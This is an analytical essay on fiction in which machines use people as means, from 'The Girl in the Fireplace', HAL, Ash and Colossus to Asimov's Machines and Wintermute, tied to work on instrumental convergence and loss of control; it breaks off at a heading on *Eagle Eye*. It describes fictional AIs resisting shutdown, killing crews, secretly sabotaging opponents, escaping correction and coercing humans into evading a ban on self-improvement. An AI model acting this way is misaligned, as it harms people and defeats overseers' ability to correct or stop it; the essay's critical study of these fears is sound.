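# Stories in which an AI uses people as means to its goal, and what they show about public fears

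## What it means for a fictional machine to use people, and what fiction can be evidence of

Scholars use the term "AI narratives" for stories about intelligent machines, from novels and films to non-fiction accounts of what such machines may do. In one recurring plot, a machine pursues a goal, usually a task that people gave it, by putting people to work, recruiting them, consuming their bodies or accepting their deaths as a consequence. Some writers on AI risk warn that real systems could do much the same, and commentators treat the fiction as a sign of what the public fears. Whether the stories can be evidence of either the danger or the fear depends a good deal on what happens in them.

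### A ship without spare parts

Steven Moffat's "The Girl in the Fireplace", a 2006 episode of the BBC science-fiction series *Doctor Who*, is an unusually clear example of the plot. The Doctor, a time-travelling hero, boards a drifting spaceship of the fifty-first century with two companions. An ion storm has knocked out 82 per cent of the ship's systems, more than fifty crew members are missing, and only clockwork repair droids remain. The companions find a human eye in a camera and, behind a hatch, a human heart connected to the machinery, because the droids have used the crew as spare parts. In tardis.guide's transcript, *The Girl in the Fireplace*, a droid answers "We did not have the parts" when the Doctor asks why the repairs have taken so long, and gives the same answer both times he asks where the crew went.

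The droids' assigned goal is to repair the ship, but they have no parts. Finding parts becomes a goal too, though only for the sake of the repair, and the nearest usable parts are the crew's organs. "No one told it the crew weren't on the menu," the Doctor says. Whoever gave the order named a result and left out a limit that a human engineer would have taken for granted.

The droids bear the crew no malice. When Reinette, the future Madame de Pompadour, orders a droid to answer questions, it answers them, and when she tells it to get out, it leaves. They have come to eighteenth-century France for her brain, which they mean to install as the ship's computer. She finally says she will not go with them, and a droid replies that they do not require her feet. Her refusal has no bearing on the repair and doesn't anger them.

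The droids resist being switched off only while they can still finish the repair. When the Doctor switches them off at a console, one droid restarts itself and the switch moves back. Later he cuts their last link to the ship, so they can never finish the job, and they wind down where they stand.

The droids' hunt for Reinette doesn't fit this account. They could have taken the ship to a repair yard, as the Doctor points out, and a broken ship gives them no sound reason to pursue one particular Frenchwoman. The closing shot reveals that the ship bears her name. The Doctor guesses that damage to the computer's memory caused the confusion, and *We did not have the parts*, on the programme's official site, doctorwho.tv, gives the same explanation. The hunt is therefore a malfunction, whereas a working machine might use the crew as the droids did if it were given a careless order. The use of the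 crew is more interesting here because better engineering of the droids' memory would not have prevented it.

### Goals, means and control

A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it helps to reach the final one. The droids' final goal is to repair the ship. Obtaining organs, opening doorways into France and staying switched on are instrumental goals. To use people as means is to treat them as labour, agents, material or acceptable losses in reaching a goal, without regard to their consent. If the definition left out consent, it would also cover a transplant surgeon who uses an organ with the donor's permission.

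A story of this kind needs only one goal and one plan. Instrumental convergence is the much broader hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early statement of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that harmless goals do not guarantee a harmless system, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, guard their goals against modification, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

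Most later authors quote the wording of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which calls a means convergent if having it would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means. He is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He returned to the idea of convergent means in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

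Bostrom pairs the hypothesis with the orthogonality thesis, according to which almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have no goal except calculating the digits of pi. In many situations, it would still have reason to gather unlimited resources and remove threats, and it might cooperate with people only as long as doing so yielded more digits. Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats and that they "certainly constitute physical resources". The droids regard the crew in this way, and Bostrom's argument extends the point to machines with almost any goal.

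Critics question the step from "useful" to "pursued". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition joins two claims, one about what would help an agent and another about what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading arguments do not establish this. His objection applies quite directly to Moffat's droids, which have a single goal. If a droid had also valued the crew's lives, it would not have taken their hearts, even though the hearts would have been just as useful.

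Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the hypothesis and tries to make it precise. He models an agent that assigns every possible outcome a value between 0 and 1. At each choice, the agent takes the option with the highest expected value (the average of the outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities), assuming it will keep choosing well afterwards. To represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, he draws the values at random from a distribution that favours no outcome and rules out no assignment of values. Roughly, a goal is convergent if an agent with randomly drawn values is more likely than not to pursue it.

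Power passes this test on several definitions of power. But Tarsney also proves that many sets of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's final goals, and in those cases the hypothesis predicts nothing. It predicts more about agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A few clockwork droids on a wrecked ship don't have such a chance, but many fictional machines do, which may be part of why the hypothesis can seem obvious to people who have watched enough films.

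Value mismatch is a gap between the goal a machine was given and what the people who gave it wanted. Researchers more often call this a failure of value alignment. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) notes that science fiction has often expressed the fear of such a gap, and quotes an early version from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener warned in 1960 that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

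The other term, loss of control, corresponds to Wiener's condition about interference. It is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off a system. Mismatch without loss of control is often just a nuisance. Thorstad recalls a learning agent whose designers rewarded it for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. People notice this sort of failure and change the reward. The spaceship's crew came to harm only because the order omitted them and they also had no way of stopping the machines that carried it out.

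Mismatch can also contribute to the loss of control. An article in Scientific American describes a hypothetical robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so even though nobody gave it a wish to live, it has an incentive to disable its off switch, and perhaps to kill anyone likely to interfere. The droid that restarts itself at the console behaves in much the same way.

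### The other plot: robot rebellion

In a robot rebellion, machines turn on their makers out of resentment, hatred or a wish for freedom. The purest example is probably AM, the war computer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). AM has killed everyone on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. It hates humans because they gave it a mind and left that mind trapped in a machine. When the captives find a way to kill one another, AM reshapes the last survivor into a creature that cannot harm itself, so that it can keep torturing him.

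If the droids had had a crate of spare parts before they started work, the crew would have been safe. No substitute would satisfy AM, because it wants the suffering of its five victims for its own sake. One could say that AM uses them as means to its revenge, but this blurs the difference. Asking whether a substitute would have satisfied the machine is a fairly reliable way to tell the two plots apart.

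Bostrom would call AM a case of anthropomorphism, since he sees no reason to expect an artificial mind to have human-like passions. But a mind can lack those passions and still be dangerous, as the droids are.

Skynet, the military defence computer of the *Terminator* films, is harder to place. In *Terminator 2* (1991), its operators try to shut it down when it becomes self-aware, and it responds by starting a nuclear war. Taken as self-defence, this resembles the coffee robot at a much larger scale. But Skynet was built to defend a country and destroys it, and no chain of reasoning leads from the task to the killing. In the first film (1984), it has come to regard all people as a threat, which makes them obstacles more than means, though in the future the film describes, it also keeps some prisoners alive to load corpses. The films barely indicate what Skynet wants to survive for, so they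 don't settle whether it acts out of rebellion or cold prudence.

Many stories mix the plots. HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) kills for the sake of a mission, then pleads in fear as an astronaut disconnects it. The machines of *The Matrix* (1999) win a war against humanity and afterwards farm human bodies for power. Even the indifferent repair machines in "The Girl in the Fireplace" are presented as monsters, with grinning masks, blades and a ticking from under a child's bed. A viewer may be frightened by the masks without thinking about the repairs, so it is risky to infer a particular fear from the fact that a story frightened people.

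### Three claims a story might support

Someone who offers a story like these as evidence may be claiming that its makers or audience have a fear, that the story spreads the fear, or that real systems would act this way. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, because showing that one is true neither proves nor disproves the others. A person can learn from films to fear something that really is dangerous, and a writer can describe a real danger without fearing it.

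Bostrom borrows an illustration from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Covers of pulp science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had given the alien human tastes, presumably without asking what a giant insect would find attractive. Such a cover is fairly good evidence about the people who drew it, but not about aliens. A plot alone can still mislead about its maker. Russell T Davies, the executive producer of *Doctor Who*, became interested in Madame de Pompadour, and in a fake chess-playing automaton of her century called the Turk, while researching a drama about Casanova. Moffat's episode also drew on Audrey Niffenegger's novel *The Time Traveler's Wife*, and Davies described the result as practically a love story. A fear of intelligent machines may also have played a part, but the episode's origins can be explained without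 one, and it would take interviews, letters or drafts to show that it did.

Audience figures are also hard to interpret. The first broadcast drew 7.9 million viewers, but that number doesn't show why they watched. Counts across many works can show how common a plot is and reduce the risk of relying on one convenient example, but they too measure what people made or bought, so people's feelings still have to be inferred. Researchers can ask about fear directly in surveys and interviews.

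The claim that a story *spreads* fear is a causal claim. In a 2023 retrospective on the fan site The Doctor Who Companion, the reviewer turns from the clockwork droids to real systems, remarking that "this is exactly why we should be terrified of AI logic". But the reviewer may have been worried about AI already, since the review appeared seventeen years after the broadcast, in a year full of public argument about chatbots. Showing that a story causes fear requires a comparison, ideally an experiment that randomly assigns people to watch or not, or at least measurements of the same people before and after. A survey that found more fear among fans of such films would not be enough, because fearful people may seek them out.

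A plot cannot count as an observation of how real systems would behave. The droids cut up the crew because Moffat wrote the scene that way, and in another script they might have sent a distress call. Arguments about goal-directed agents and records of what actual systems have done are relevant to the question. Stories can still help to present the argument. Thorstad quotes one from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it induces tumours in every living human being so that it can test millions of compounds at once. The system uses people as test subjects, much as the droids use the crew as spare parts. The story is persuasive only if a system that capable would take the request that literally.

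Thorstad doubts it would. He gave GPT-4o, by his own account far from the best model, the same sole aim and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea that a machine cannot recognise a limit its orders leave out. It is much weaker evidence about how a machine would act, because Thorstad's question named the monstrous step and asked for a judgement on it. Nobody asked the droids such a question. They turned to the crew for parts when they ran out in the middle of a job. The closest real comparison is with what AI agents have done when they got stuck on a task and no one was asking them to judge the next step.

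## Stories in which a machine sacrifices or rules people to fulfil its orders

The clockwork droids in "The Girl in the Fireplace" took the crew apart because the order to repair the ship did not mention the crew. Literal obedience to a careless order explains some dangerous machines in fiction better than others. An order may name a result but leave out something else that the people who gave it wanted. A machine may be given two orders and be unable to obey both. Or an order may state exactly what the owner wants, even though carrying it out harms everyone else.

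These faults can be told apart by what would repair them. Someone who gave a badly specified order could write a better one. If two orders conflict, withdrawing one or saying which comes first would be enough. But an owner who is content with the order has no reason to change it, so only someone with power over the owner can protect the people in the machine's way. There is no value mismatch in this last case, because the machine's goal is just what the people who set it wanted.

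### HAL and the secret of the mission

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three more are in hibernation. HAL predicts that a part in the ship's antenna will fail, but the astronauts can find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a soundproof pod and agree to disconnect HAL if it turns out to be mistaken, but HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is working outside the ship, cuts off life support to the three sleepers and locks Bowman out, telling him, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it."

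If HAL means what it says, it considers the crew an acceptable loss because they are about to disconnect the computer on which the mission it was given by its superiors on Earth depends. But Kubrick gives viewers reasons to suspect other motives. HAL has told a television interviewer that computers of its series are incapable of error, so it may be unable to admit that it has made one. While Bowman is disconnecting it, HAL says that it is afraid. Bowman then learns from a recorded briefing that, of those awake, only HAL had known the real purpose of the voyage. The briefing doesn't explain the killings. Kubrick encouraged people to speculate about the film and declined to settle the matter.

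Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick and wrote the novel alongside the film, was much more explicit. His HAL has a general duty to relay information accurately and specific orders to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. In the sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer, Dr Chandra, works out what happened. He had built HAL for "the accurate processing of information without distortion or concealment", but officials had then ordered it to conceal an alien object found on the Moon, for reasons of national security. HAL found that it could satisfy both sets of instructions by killing the crew, because it would then have nobody to lie to.

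Conflicting orders are therefore the usual explanation for HAL's behaviour, and Clarke's sequel offers a rough test of it. Chandra restarts HAL, and when the humans can escape only by leaving HAL behind to be destroyed, he tells it so. HAL goes along with the plan and, now that nobody requires it to deceive the people on board, does not harm them even to save itself.

Still, conflicting orders don't lead to murder by themselves. HAL could have told the astronauts the secret, or told Earth that it could not go on keeping it. Killing them looks like a solution only if both orders place no value on their lives, and the same omission led to the deaths of the droids' crew. In the first novel, HAL also kills because it fears death. It has never slept and does not realise that someone could switch it on again, so it thinks being disconnected means dying. In that version, the conflicting orders explain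 why HAL starts to make mistakes, but its fear of death does more to explain the killings.

The conflict began between HAL's designers, who wanted a computer that told the truth, and security officials, who wanted a secret kept. Apparently nobody compared the two requests before HAL had to act on both. In Clarke's sequel, the order to keep the secret came from Heywood Floyd, an official of the National Council on Astronautics. In the 1984 film of the sequel, the White House is responsible instead of Floyd.

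In Clarke and Kubrick's earliest draft, the computer is a roughly humanoid robot called Socrates. To demonstrate it, its designer asks it to turn off the oxygen to two people in hibernation. Socrates refuses, citing the First Law of Robotics, the rule against injuring human beings that governs the robots in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950). In a later draft, the computer is called Athena, and when Poole dies it announces that it must "replace him with a spare unit". Athena also refuses to let Bowman leave the ship to fetch a drifting antenna, because "Directive 15" forbids leaving the ship unattended. The antenna drifts further away while Bowman reprograms Athena.

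HAL kills the three sleepers, which Socrates, the robot in an early draft, refuses to do. Drafts are one of the few kinds of evidence that can help show what a story's makers feared, and these look mostly like two men trying out plots. Either of them may also have been uneasy about computers, but a writer who starts with a robot that refuses to kill is probably not expressing a fixed fear of machines.

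### The faithful machine in *Alien*

In Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979), viewers can read the machine's order on a screen. The commercial ship *Nostromo* is hauling ore home when its computer, which the crew call Mother, wakes them to investigate a signal. Under their contracts, they lose their pay if they refuse. On the planet, a creature attaches itself to the face of a crewman, Kane. Ripley, the officer in charge on board, cites the quarantine rules and won't let the landing party back in, but Ash, the science officer, opens the door. A second creature grows inside Kane, bursts out of him and begins to kill the others.

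Ripley eventually questions Mother and finds the company's order to bring the organism back for analysis. The order makes all other considerations secondary and ends with the words "Crew expendable". Ash then tries to kill her, and in the struggle the others discover that Ash is an android.

The company set both this goal and the ranking, so Ash has very little left to infer. The Doctor complained that no one had told the clockwork droids not to use the crew, but here the company had considered the crew and decided they could be sacrificed. It had also replaced the regular science officer with Ash shortly before the voyage. Letting Kane in, keeping the creature alive and attacking Ripley once she has read the order are all sensible steps for a machine with these instructions.

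The conflict in *Alien* is between the company and its employees, which is why some critics take the company to be the film's real villain. The order Ash follows is perfectly clear, so rewording it more clearly would not have saved anyone. A more competent android would have delivered the specimen with less trouble, and the crew would have died anyway.

Of the machines in these stories, Ash, the android in *Alien*, best fits the usual explanation of its behaviour, that it is following orders. But its orders don't explain everything it says. After the crew have knocked its head off and rewired it to answer questions, Ash tells them that it admires the creature's purity and that they have its sympathies. The order didn't require it to say either. Perhaps Ash has tastes of its own, or perhaps the film-makers wanted a chilling speech. The plot doesn't depend on the admiration, since Mother, the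 ship's computer, expresses none and serves the same order by diverting the ship and waking the crew to investigate.

HAL's superiors hid something from the astronauts but wanted them home alive, while Ash's superiors considered the crew expendable. Anyone who counts both films as "machine kills crew" will record one fear where there may well be two. A person can fear that a machine will go wrong without worrying about who owns it, or fear the owner while expecting the machine to work very well.

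### Protection that nobody can refuse

In these stories, machines that rule people tend to have kinder orders than machines that sacrifice them. Astounding Science Fiction printed Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" in July 1947 under a line that summarizes most of the plot: "To serve and obey mankind was good; to protect—was to destroy!"

Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers. One afternoon he finds that a rival agency has opened, apparently overnight, staffed entirely by small, black, graceful machines called humanoids. Each wears a yellow name plate bearing their Prime Directive, "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The next morning a humanoid is waiting in his office with a form that would assign all his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. Underhill says he would rather run his own business and take care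 of himself. The humanoid replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, since people no longer need to care for themselves.

Up to this point the humanoids have used no force. They take over Two Rivers through ordinary commerce. They offer every household a free trial, and they deposit so much money at the local bank that the cashier calls in Underhill's loans. One of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he doesn't have to work any more, and the trucking company that delivers Underhill's stock has already signed itself over to them. When Underhill absent-mindedly drives through a red light, a humanoid pulls him over. It explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings, that every car will soon have a humanoid driver, and that the town will need no police once every person is "completely supervised". The machines keep asking for Underhill's consent,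 but his answer makes no difference.

Almost everything people do carries some risk, so a machine with an unlimited duty to guard them from harm has a reason to let them do almost nothing. The humanoids treat the unhappiness of people who resist as one more thing to cure, and they operate on those people's brains, which leaves them content.

Underhill's lodger, a sick old man named Sledge, turns out to be the inventor of the humanoids. His earlier discovery of a new physical force had led to a war that destroyed his home planet, and in his grief he built machines that would look after people and that no one could misuse. He now tries to destroy their central brain with a beam he has built. The beam fails, and the humanoids take him away for surgery. He comes back cheerful, with no memory of what he did. Underhill rides home with his hands folded, in a car he is not allowed to drive, because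 there is nothing left for him to do.

Readers usually take this as the classic case of a badly specified goal, and it largely is one. Sledge's directive is to guard people from harm, but it doesn't count the loss of their freedom as a harm. The humanoids show no sign of HAL's trouble with conflicting orders, even though "obey" is also in their motto and could conflict with guarding people. They obey when obedience is safe and overrule people when it isn't, as if guarding already ranked above obeying.

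Rewriting the directive would be hard, however. People who value freedom still disagree about how much danger an adult or a child may choose, and no wording short enough for a name plate will settle the question. People would normally try such an order, notice the problems and change it. But Sledge had seen what people did with his last invention, so he deliberately put his machines beyond human control to prevent misuse, which also means that nobody can correct them.

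The story is also a borderline case of using people as means. A humanoid truthfully tells Underhill that "we require no human service". The machines don't want labour, bodies or agents. They do ignore consent, and they evidently regard Sledge's memories as an acceptable loss, but they do both for the benefit of the people affected. The humanoids would have no purpose without people, whereas HAL and Ash would be better off with no crew aboard.

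Williamson, unusually, left good evidence of what he was afraid of. In a 1991 interview he said that he wrote the story just after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had made people worry about inventions developed with the best intentions. The theme in his notes was that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive". Much later, he said, he realised that the emotion in the story came from his early childhood on an isolated ranch in Mexico. His mother, terrified of the surroundings, kept him too long in a crib his father had built, and he felt trapped by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. If he was right, the strongest feeling in one of the best-known stories about robots came from how he felt about his parents as a child. But he gave this account more than forty years after writing the story, and authors may find patterns in their work that weren't there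 when they wrote it.

D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and Joseph Sargent's film adaptation, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), depict a much harsher ruler. The United States (in the novel, the United States of North America) gives the computer Colossus sole and irreversible control of its nuclear weapons. The President believes that a calm, logical, tamper-proof machine will be safer than human commanders. Colossus promptly detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to be connected to it. The two machines soon exchange messages that no one can follow, so the governments cut the link. Each computer then launches a missile at the other's country and refuses to intervene until the link is restored.

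The governments give in. In the film, Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers destroy both missiles, but the explosions still kill thousands of people. The merged system then orders the killing of Guardian's creator, whom it considers redundant, and keeps Charles Forbin, the designer of Colossus, alive under constant surveillance. Forbin's colleagues try to overload the system, and in the film it has the programmers responsible shot. Technicians also secretly try to disarm the warheads. In a worldwide broadcast in the film, Colossus announces that it has prevented war, as its designers intended, and then detonates two of the missiles in their silos as a lesson.

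Colossus rules people by a method its owners built into it. Nuclear deterrence always consisted of a threat to kill very large numbers of people if their government misbehaved, and the owners made that threat more credible by ensuring that no one could call it off. They had meant it for the inhabitants of other countries, who had not consented to it either, and they objected when Colossus threatened them too. Colossus therefore began, much like Ash, as a machine that served its owner against everyone else. People generally describe it as a defence computer that took its instructions too far, because its makers wanted peace with themselves in charge but asked only for peace. That is partly right, since a machine ordered to prevent war might well conclude that governments cause war, but it overlooks the threat the owners had already built in.

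Some of Colossus's conduct goes beyond any order to keep the peace. It risks a nuclear exchange to restore a data connection before it has announced any plan for the world. It also wants a larger computer, on Crete in the film and the Isle of Wight in the novel, and will remove the island's whole population to make room, though Omohundro expected machines with almost any goal to seek more computing power as a means. It also assures Forbin that people will come to love it, which would reduce its need for missiles. In the film Forbin answers "Never!" The novel adds a final, less certain "Never?", so Jones leaves open the possibility that Colossus is right about him.

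### The good of humanity, judged twice

Asimov wanted to write a different kind of robot story. Roger Clarke, a writer on information technology, quotes him as saying that he grew tired of a "hundred-times-told tale" about the dangers of knowledge. "My robots were machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers," Asimov said. He and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science Fiction*, worked out three laws for them. The first is that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The second is that it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and the third is that it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

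These laws address two of the faults in advance by ranking a robot's orders, which nobody did for HAL, and by forbidding a robot to sacrifice a crew on its owner's orders. In "Robbie", the first story in *I, Robot*, a father tells his nervous wife that the First Law makes harm to a human being "a mathematical impossibility". In the last story, "The Evitable Conflict", machines harm people because of the First Law.

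In 2052, four enormous computers, the Machines, manage the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, believes that famine and unemployment have ended and that people follow the Machines' directions because they know it is wise. But as the story opens, small errors have appeared, and it seems to Byerley that the Machines "are starting to glitch" (Deseret News, 2026). A food plant in Tientsin has laid off several thousand workers, and a canal in Mexico is two months late.

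No human can check the Machines for faults, because mathematicians designed a brain to help design a more complicated one, and so on through ten steps, until nobody understood the result. Byerley had the original data on one bad decision put to a Machine, along with its own answer and the actual outcome, and asked it to explain the difference. It answered, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley tours the regions and hears about two men. Rama Vrasayana ran an iodine plant. The Machine allowed a more efficient competitor to open in the same city and, oddly, failed to warn Vrasayana to modernise or merge, so he lost the plant and took a lesser job with his rival. Francisco Villafranca was the engineer in charge of the canal when part of it caved in. The Machine found that his figures had neglected the effect of heavy rain. He insisted that it had given him a different answer the first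 time and resigned. LitCharts' *The Evitable Conflict* notes that both men belonged to the Society for Humanity, a movement opposed to the Machines. Byerley concludes that members of the Society have been disobeying instructions, and he wants to outlaw it.

The robot psychologist Susan Calvin instead argues that the Machines are making the errors on purpose, to move their opponents quietly out of positions of influence. Shmoop's *I, Robot "The Evitable Conflict" Summary* quotes her restatement of the First Law, under which a Machine may not harm humanity as a whole or let it come to harm by doing nothing. Destroying the Machines would do humanity great harm, so they must protect themselves.

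This reasoning reverses Asimov's ranking. The Third Law puts a robot's survival last, but a machine that considers itself indispensable can protect itself under the First Law, ahead of any human order. Its survival is an instrumental goal, as it is for the robot that can't fetch coffee once it's switched off. If Calvin is right, the Machine also gave Villafranca a false answer that led to a cave-in, which buried part of a construction site. The regional official who tells Byerley about the cave-in says nobody died, as far as he remembers.

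The trouble seems to come less from the First Law's wording than from a conflict between its two orders. The law refers to "a human being" and the Machines needed a rule about humanity, but the original wording protects individuals, which most people would want, and the Machines set it aside. A robot nursemaid can usually avoid injuring anyone and also avoid standing by while someone comes to harm. A computer that runs the economy can't. If it lets the efficient iodine plant open, Vrasayana suffers, and if it forbids the plant, everyone who needs iodine pays more. Any decision injures somebody, and so does making no decision, so the Machines can only weigh some people's harm against others', and the damage to an opponent's career is small by comparison.

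Byerley is horrified at first to learn that people no longer have a say in their future. Calvin replies that they never had much of one, because economic and natural forces beyond their control had always shaped their lives, and the Machines at least manage those forces well. Asimov gives her the stronger argument, but he leaves out Villafranca's view, and both speakers may be biased towards robots. Calvin calls robots "a cleaner, better breed than we are" at the beginning of the book, and an earlier story strongly hints that Byerley is one himself.

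In Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* (2004), VIKI, the central computer of a robot manufacturer in Chicago in 2035, reasons in a similar way. It concludes that human beings, left to themselves, will cause their own extinction, and it reinterprets the Three Laws as a duty to protect the species. It takes control of the company's newest robots, which destroy the older models, impose a curfew and overpower anyone who fights back. The head of the company is found strangled in his office. Detective Del Spooner, Calvin and a robot named Sonny destroy VIKI, and the film presents this as a rescue.

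Proyas prepares the audience for that verdict early on. Spooner hates robots because one pulled him from a sinking car and left a twelve-year-old girl to drown, after calculating that he was more likely to survive. The robot could save only one person and chose the one with better odds, as a human rescuer might have done, so it didn't use anyone as a means. But Spooner thinks a human would have tried to save the child, and a viewer who agrees with him distrusts this sort of calculation well before VIKI explains its own.

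The two verdicts differ mainly because the Machines' victims lose directorships, whereas VIKI's are strangled. The Machines also have about a decade without war or hunger to support their case, while VIKI has only a prediction that nobody can test. VIKI does rather better on consent, though, because it tells Spooner what it is doing and why, and the people of Chicago know that they have something to resist. The Machines hide their purpose so that nobody will resist it. A reader who finds VIKI monstrous and the Machines acceptable is probably judging by the amount of violence, and may not have any settled objection to machines ruling people.

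The two verdicts are an unreliable measure of how public feeling changed between 1950 and 2004. Campbell printed "With Folded Hands" in *Astounding* less than three years before "The Evitable Conflict", so readers of the same magazine saw machine guardians presented first as a nightmare and then as a fairly comfortable answer to war. He also asked Williamson for a new ending when the novelette became a novel, and in that version people defeat the humanoids with psychic powers. The film began in 1995 as *Hardwired*, a murder mystery by Jeff Vintar with no connection to Asimov, in which VIKI was already one of the suspects. Vintar added the Three Laws and Susan Calvin only after the studio decided to use Asimov's title, and he spent several years expanding the script beyond its single crime scene to suit a big-budget production. The army of robots in the streets may show what the studio thought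 such a film needed as much as what anyone feared.

The stories also reached audiences of very different sizes. *Colossus: The Forbin Project* cost about $2 million to make and took $308,828 in the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked. *I, Robot* took $353.1 million worldwide. If films teach people what to fear from a machine meant to keep them safe, far more people will have learned it from *I, Robot*, in which a detective stops the machine, VIKI, in one night, than from *Colossus*.

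## Stories in which a machine recruits, coerces or deceives people into working for it

Many fictional machines lack anything like VIKI's army of robots or Colossus's missiles. They can watch, calculate and talk, but they must find people to open the safe or carry the bomb into the building.

In these stories, a machine usually approaches people who can supply what it lacks. A machine without a body needs someone to do physical work. One without legal standing can't sign a lease or hold a bank account in its own name, so it needs a person or a company as a front. Others need someone to reach something behind a locked door or on a computer with no outside connection. Some have a built-in prohibition that only a human can lift. The prohibition can restrain the machine exactly as its designers intended and still fail if the machine gets a person to lift it.

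### The crew in *Neuromancer*

In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the artificial intelligence Wintermute wants to merge with another AI, Neuromancer. Both belong to Tessier-Ashpool, a family company with a villa on an orbiting resort. Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but the company owns the computer it runs on. The law forbids any AI to make itself more intelligent. A police force named after Alan Turing enforces the ban, and every AI carries a device that will destroy it if it tries. The merger requires a hacker to break through electronic defences and someone in the villa to speak a password that Wintermute's design prevents it from learning. TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, also mentions a mechanical lock in the villa that Wintermute can't hack.

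Wintermute's front man is Armitage, who seems to be a rich retired officer. He used to be Colonel Willis Corto, the survivor of a wartime raid that his superiors had expected to fail. Wintermute reached him through a small computer in a French hospital, when he could do little more than eat and could hardly have consented. It built the Armitage personality over what remained of him. Armitage hires and pays the others, and at first they take him for the boss.

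One of them is Case, a hacker. His former employers caught him stealing and damaged his nervous system with a toxin, which left him unable to connect his mind to cyberspace, the simulated space in which hackers work. Armitage pays a clinic to repair the damage, but tells Case that fifteen sacs of the same toxin are now attached to his arteries and slowly dissolving. If Case finishes the job in time, Armitage will give him an enzyme that detaches the sacs before they open. Otherwise the toxin will cripple him again. The surgeons have also given Case a new pancreas, which stops amphetamine and cocaine from affecting him. Armitage says this has freed him from a dangerous dependency, and that the sacs have given him a new one.

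Case wants so badly to be back in cyberspace that he weeps when he gets there, but Armitage still needs a hold on him. Armitage has to provide the cure in advance, because Case is no use without it, and a cured hacker could walk away. The threat of the poison sacs keeps Case from leaving. He asks Molly, the mercenary who guards him, whether the story is true. "Maybe, maybe not," she says. "Works either way." She doesn't think a scan would find the sacs, so Case has to act as if they are real.

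Wintermute has a different hold on each of the others. Molly works for money and, she says, professional pride. She rations drugs to Peter Riviera, an illusionist and addict. The crew's adviser is a recording of a dead hacker, the Dixie Flatline, which wants to be erased when the job is over. Wintermute tells Case that it prefers "situations to plans" and has had to work with what it found, so it is hard for the crew to know how much it has arranged. When Riviera stages a cruel show using a hologram of Molly's body, she suspects that Wintermute wanted her to hate him before she followed him into the villa. Case lies awake wondering whether Wintermute had his former girlfriend killed, and decides he has no reason to think so.

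At the start, Molly admits that she doesn't know "who or what" they are working for. Later, Wintermute speaks to Case directly, in the form of people he remembers, and answers many of his questions candidly. It can't tell him what will follow the merger, because it doesn't know. *Something Bigger*, an unsigned essay on the novel's two AIs, points to the passage where Wintermute compares its compulsion to a salmon's drive to swim upstream. Case eventually helps pressure 3Jane, a member of the family, into speaking the password. He tells her he has no idea what will happen if Wintermute wins, except that something will change.

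The Turing police arrest Case and accuse him of having no care for his species. SuperSummary, a study guide, quotes them: "For thousands of years men dreamed of pacts with demons." The charge is harsh, since Case believes he has poison in his arteries, though he also wanted the job. Wintermute kills the agents by turning nearby machines on them. It had also made an eight-year-old boy leave a key where the crew would need it, then killed him so that nobody else would find the key. When Armitage breaks down and becomes Corto again, Wintermute kills him too, by jamming open the hatch of his escape craft. According to LitCharts' *Chapter 17*, Wintermute tells Case that Armitage was already gone and that the man who was left was no use.

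Case and Molly fare much better. The merged AI pays them, and Case gets a change of blood that removes the poison. Gibson never explains why the AI keeps its word. By then it spans the world's networks, so the payment costs it almost nothing, and Case could not have forced it to pay.

### Orders by phone in *Eagle Eye*

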